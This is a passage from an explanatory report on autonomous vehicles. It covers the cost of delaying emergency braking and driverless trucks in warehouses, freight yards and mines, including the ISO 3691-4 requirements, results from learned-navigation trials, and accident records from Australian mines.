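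For that reason, simpler protection is the best first use of money. Its main gap is that seat belts and helmets don't protect pedestrians. Lower speeds and safer crossings would help pedestrians most directly. Emergency braking could help too, but only if it recognises them. The network that Varma and colleagues trained on European streets in 2018 was much worse at recognising people in India. Recognition has since improved, but governments would still have good reason to test emergency braking on local streets before requiring it.

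### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the distance its cars covered. If that is right, a regulator who had kept the cars off the streets until they were nearly perfect would have allowed hundreds of avoidable crashes. Poorer countries have more deaths to prevent, so waiting could do more harm there.

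This argument assumes that the benefit carries over. In a hypothetical country, cars suitable for emergency braking are involved in 1,000 deaths a year. If the feature would prevent a fifth of them, each year of delay means 200 avoidable deaths. If it would instead raise deaths by a fifth, through misplaced trust and sudden stops, each year of early use adds 200 deaths. Since the possible harm is the same either way, the decision depends on which outcome is more likely, and a record from Phoenix is little help in judging that.

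A limited trial would help if its results were judged by injuries rather than deaths. Fitting the feature to 2% of those cars would put at most 4 extra lives a year at risk. Those cars would be involved in about 20 deaths a year without the feature, 16 if it works and 24 if it does harm. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Injuries are much more common. Assuming 20 injured people for every death, which is within the range implied by WHO's world totals, there would be about 320 injuries a year if the feature works and 480 if it does harm, and a year could be enough to tell which is happening.

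The case for delay also depends on which driver the system is compared with. A system slightly safer than the average local driver would save lives in a country with many crashes, but it could still fail the UN's test, which requires it to match a competent and careful driver. Reimer's standard is stricter: as robotaxis expand, they should be "magnitudes safer" than people. Such a standard may be necessary for public trust, but where the average driver is much more dangerous than a careful one, it would also keep some life-saving systems off the road.

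## Warehouses, freight yards and mines

Warehouses, freight yards and mines often lack painted lanes and traffic lights, and mine roads are usually unpaved, so these sites count as unstructured. They can still be narrow, well-known domains, because a single company draws the map, sets the speed limits, decides who may enter and trains the people who work there. That company can make people around the vehicles behave much more predictably than a regulator can on public roads, even though the regulator can limit where self-driving cars operate.

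### Road-trained policies on industrial sites

No published test appears to have moved a driving policy trained on roads into a warehouse or freight yard. The evidence that learned driving fails there is indirect, and comes mainly from planners performing worse when moved from one city to another and from robots trained in some warehouses doing worse in others. The tests of urban driving systems in UnsDrive's simulated mine add little, because those systems had probably been trained on mine data.

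The claim is probably true of a road policy moved unchanged. A planner that needs a chain of lanes would have no route to follow between storage racks. But its failure would be weak evidence about domain shift between roads, because the vehicle, sensors and task would change too. Many warehouse robots turn on the spot, for instance, which a car cannot do. Operators also have little reason to try, since driverless trucks already work indoors by simpler means.

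### How driverless trucks find their way

The oldest method uses a guide in the floor, such as a buried wire or a strip of magnetic tape. A sensor under the truck measures the sideways distance to the guide, and the controller steers to bring that distance back to zero. The guide serves as a lane marking, but a truck that depends on it cannot drive round a pallet left on the route.

Other trucks navigate by reflectors mounted at surveyed positions on walls and columns. A rotating laser measures the direction of each reflector, and often its distance, and a computer calculates the truck's position from several of them. Newer trucks can instead match a laser scan of the walls and racks to a stored map.

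Once the truck has its position, a global planner usually computes a route and a local planner follows it while avoiding obstacles, according to *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026). Engineers set the local planner's parameters by hand and have to retune them for each new type of robot and each building. Learned navigation replaces the local planner with a network that turns camera images into speed and turning commands, so engineers can adapt it by training. Of these methods, only learned navigation depends on the building resembling its training images.

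### The safety scanner

A separate safety-rated scanner can stop the truck, whatever system is steering it. The scanner sweeps a laser beam across a horizontal plane, usually just above the floor. If anything enters a protective field in front of the truck, the safety circuit cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The planner cannot override this circuit, and the scanner does not have to identify the object.

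The field must be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance,

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. These examples assume a delay of 0.3 seconds:

| Speed | Floor | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Dry | 1 m/s² | 1.6 m |
| 1.5 m/s | Wet | 0.5 m/s² | 2.7 m |
| 1.1 m/s | Dry | 1 m/s² | 0.9 m |
| 0.3 m/s | Dry | 1 m/s² | 0.1 m |

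With the same delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 18 metres to stop. A car that stopped whenever anything entered the next 18 metres of road could hardly move in city traffic. The method works indoors because the trucks are slow and the operator can keep their paths fairly clear.

### What ISO 3691-4 requires

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, including forklifts and mobile robots. Its current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), sets requirements for the building as well as the vehicle. It defines the floor as a "level, smooth, prepared surface", such as concrete or asphalt, and has a mandatory annex on preparing the areas where trucks operate, so the site owner in effect has to build the operational design domain. It does not cover the additional hazards of public roads, or of trucks intended for places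 open to untrained people.

The standard defines a confined zone as an enclosed space designed to keep everyone out, and a restricted zone as an area that only authorised people may enter. An operating hazard zone is an area where a truck could endanger someone, for example because there is little clearance.

According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition, that edition lists 27 safety functions and sets a minimum performance level for each, on a reliability scale from a to e. Brake control and the detection of people need level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A hundred trucks that each ran 6,000 hours a year would have fewer than one such failure a year between them, and it would hurt someone only if they were in the way at the time.

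The truck must stop before it or its load touches a stationary person. It may travel at its rated speed if person detection is active and there is more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead. If detection is muted, the truck is limited to 0.3 metres per second with the same clearances, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings. The truck may then restart by itself only if that is acceptable under a risk assessment.

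According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. At 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor, the truck in the table would hit someone who stepped out a metre ahead and stood still. At 1.1 metres per second it would just stop in time, so a lower speed limit at the ends of aisles would prevent some of these collisions.

### What changes inside a warehouse

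Indoor trucks do not meet monsoon mud or cattle, but their surroundings still change.

| Change | Possible effect | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Moved racks | The laser scan no longer matches the map, and the truck loses its position | Update the map before trucks return |
| Overhanging load | The load projects above the scanner's plane | Check loads, or add sensors higher up |
| Raised forks on another truck | The scanner's beam passes underneath | Require drivers to lower forks |
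| Shiny or wet floor | Reflections disturb the sensors, or braking takes longer | Clear spills and lower the speed |
| Edge of a loading dock | A horizontal beam meets no obstacle, so the drop registers as free space | Install barriers and mark a no-go area on the map |
| Person stepping out of an aisle | The person appears within the stopping distance | Separate walkways, and slow trucks at corners |

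A dock edge is dangerous for the same reason as a ditch beside a village road. The ground drops away, and a sensor set up to detect objects that stick up will miss the drop. Someone can mark a dock edge on the map once because it stays where it is, but a soft shoulder changes with every rainy season and nobody surveys it.

Official injury figures do not appear to separate driverless warehouse trucks from other machinery. The closest available count comes from mines. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) examined 91,957 injuries and near misses in US mine safety records from 2010 to 2020. The search found 76 that seemed to involve automation, though some turned out to be unrelated, and none involved automated mining equipment. The machines included automated palletisers, doors and conveyors, and some people broke arms or legs. In most cases,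 someone had accidentally switched a machine between manual and automatic or had not known which mode it was in. This is a known hazard of automation in general, but the count does not provide an accident rate for driverless trucks.

### Learned navigation in new warehouses

Abi Hana and colleagues ran the most informative test on a real robot, the iw.hub, a low vehicle that carries goods around warehouses. They compared three versions of a learned policy at a research centre that reproduces warehouse conditions. The first had trained only in other simulated buildings. The second had also trained in a digital copy of the centre, and the third had trained on the digital copy's images and photorealistic versions of them. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, out of about 30 per test.

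| Test | Other buildings only | Digital copy | Digital copy and photorealistic images | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Aisle | 83 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Parked robots and carts | 7 | 55 | 83 | 100 |
| Moving robots | 71 | 80 | 83 | 100 |
| Average | 65 | 83 | 92 | 100 |

Much of the loss came from the move to a real camera, and the unfamiliar building does not explain most of it. In simulation, the version trained elsewhere reached 82% of its goals in the digital copy, compared with 58% to 85% in the simulated buildings of the original benchmark. Among parked obstacles, it reached 51% in simulation but 7% on the real robot, though the size of that drop is approximate because the simulated and real runs differed in other ways. The evidence for the camera comes from the other two versions, which differed mainly in the photorealistic images.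 They were almost equal in simulation (72% and 71%) but far apart in reality (55% and 83%).

Local training also covered the obstacles in the test, parked iw.hub robots and carts, for which the original network had no category. The rise from 65% to 92% therefore combines the effects of a familiar building, familiar objects and more realistic images.

The production system drives with laser scanners and a stored map instead of a learned policy. The learned policies had one camera and no map, which makes 92% impressive, but an operator would still choose the system that never failed. The production system also had no collisions, while the best learned policy had 0.24 per run among parked obstacles. That figure is slightly too high to fit the success rate, because a collision ends a run as a failure and only 17% of runs failed. In the same test, the version trained elsewhere triggered the safety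 scanner 20.6 times per run. The scanner prevented some of the harm from a bad policy, but a robot that stops that often is of little use.

Unfamiliar layouts mattered more in *IndustryNav*, a set of 24 simulated warehouses with moving forklifts and workers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained some policies in all 24 warehouses and others in only 18, then tested both on the same 24 routes through the other six, using routes that had not appeared in training. A "blocked move" is a forward step that an obstacle cut short.

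| | Test warehouses included in training | Test warehouses left out |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation: routes completed | 11 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Imitation: blocked moves | 16% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning: routes completed | 16 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Reinforcement learning: blocked moves | 19% | 25% |

Both policies completed several fewer routes and hit more obstacles in unfamiliar warehouses. The test used so few routes that some of the difference may be chance, and Li and colleagues say repeated training runs are needed. The better versions had also trained in six more warehouses, and that variety could have helped them even if they had been tested in other buildings.

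A map made a large difference. A conventional planner with a complete map of each warehouse reached every goal. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task, reached 59% of its goals using a camera, its coordinates and a record of its recent moves, and 81% when it also had an overhead map. A warehouse operator can supply such a map, but keeping it current takes work.

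Learning can also help coordinate a fleet. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) trains a policy to decide which robots' paths to plan first. The policy remained useful in four rearranged layouts of the same warehouse without retraining. But it learns a separate representation for each position on the floor, and its performance on maps of other sizes is unknown.

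Picking up a load requires more precision than reaching it. In *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments*, Sutar, Maheshwari and Mittal (2025) used a single camera to detect pallets with up to 95% accuracy, but detected the holes for the forks with only 72%. *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (2026) reports a high success rate in unloading pallets with a vision-language-action model, but the tests used a forklift one-fourteenth of full size in a controlled setting. The paper does not claim that the model would work in other surroundings or with other pallet positions.

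### Freight yards and building sites

A freight yard is harder to control than a warehouse. Yard trucks move trailers between gates and loading docks, in rain and darkness, among visiting drivers who may not know the site's rules. The operator can still fence the yard, map it and give the trucks their own routes. Published tests of learned driving in freight yards are lacking, but *Shift & Drift* tested imitation planners in a rough substitute, a car park in Sindelfingen, where they did badly even with an exact map.

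Building sites have rougher ground and change from day to day. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a driverless forklift built for them, which loads and moves pallets in conditions up to moderate rain. In the tasks demonstrated, it achieved more than 80% of the performance of a human operator with over 20 years' experience, with little help. Its engineers designed the sensors and software for this job and are still working on other types of pallet. The result shows that automation can work on unstructured ground, but it isn't evidence about whether systems trained on roads would transfer there.

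### Driverless haul trucks

Mines provide the strongest evidence that vehicles can drive themselves without paving or painted lanes. The number of driverless haul trucks has more than doubled since 2024:

| Date | Worldwide | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | not given | 706 |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | not given |

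The 2022 figures come from Haight and Burgess-Limerick, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the trade publication Mining Technology. Mining Technology then expected close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030. The latest count, in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), is already higher, but it includes trucks that are only equipped for driverless operation. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

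According to incident reports, Australian mines use a central control system that assigns each driverless truck a path and reserves the stretch ahead of it. Vehicles with human drivers carry equipment that broadcasts their position and a screen that shows the trucks' reserved paths. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort. Trucks stop if they lose communications. Staff lower the speed limit on wet stretches and electronically lock areas that trucks must not enter.

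The roads' lanes and junctions therefore exist only in software. The trucks do not have to work out where to drive from the look of the ground, as a car would on the gravel road to the clinic. Their success is evidence that controlling the site works, but it has little bearing on whether a learned policy can generalise.

### Accident rates in mines

Mining companies report large safety gains from driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite Rio Tinto figures of 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its other sites. They caution that most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so the two groups may differ in other ways. BHP reports 75% fewer collisions at its driverless Jimblebar mine than at its mines with human drivers. At Jimblebar, truck incidents of all kinds fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between financial years 2014 and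 2018, while the mine introduced driverless trucks. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites the same fall as evidence that collision risk is markedly lower.

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), which apparently covers the same mine, found a much smaller benefit. Across 998 incidents over those years, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, which is 11% lower. The other series starts at 590, below both averages, so the two analyses probably count incidents or hours differently. The larger benefit also comes from comparing a mine's early years with its later ones, when roads and procedures may have improved anyway.

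The smaller figure could understate the benefit to people, because a driverless truck that slides out of its lane counts as an incident but has nobody in the cab. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks rather than removing them. Drivers' lack of awareness was the most common hazard for ordinary trucks, while road conditions, including objects on the road, were the most common for driverless ones.

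### How driverless trucks have failed

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks in Western Australia's official database from January 2010 to May 2021. In 18, a vehicle with a human driver entered a truck's reserved path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost traction on a wet road. The database covers only incidents that companies had to report, and it does not include hours driven, so it cannot be used to calculate an incident rate.

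The driverless trucks' inability to detect wet roads was a true perception failure. They relied on staff to set a lower speed limit, whereas human drivers notice heavier rain, slow down and warn one another over the radio. Two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar after heavy rain. Mining Technology reported that the loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h. The state's 2015 code of practice contained little about rain beyond a general statement on suspending work in bad weather. Mining Monthly later reported that the regulator was reviewing the code, partly because the technology had changed.

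Other accidents happened because people did not know what a truck would do. One night in 2014, a driverless truck turned across the path of a water cart at about 40 km/h, and the cart's driver was slightly injured. According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, the state regulator, the junction existed in the control system but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver therefore lacked the lane map that the truck was following.

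Stopping a truck does not always make it safe, either. In 2019 a communications trailer failed, and two trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communications, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*. Two operators thought the trucks themselves had lost communications and went to drive them away manually. When staff switched off the last of the other vehicles, both trucks sounded their horns and drove forward. One operator climbed into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way. The trucks had no means of detecting someone about to board. WorkSafe WA told mines to define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field.

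A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019 shows the value of an independent stop. A semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into an excavator whose operator had entered its working area. The site relied on a rule to keep the two machines apart, and no collision-avoidance system was operating. The trainee supervising the bulldozer was dealing with a fault on another one. The control system kept driving the bulldozer towards its programmed position for about 14 seconds. The bulldozer hit the excavator several times before it lost traction and the control system shut down. The excavator's operator was unhurt.
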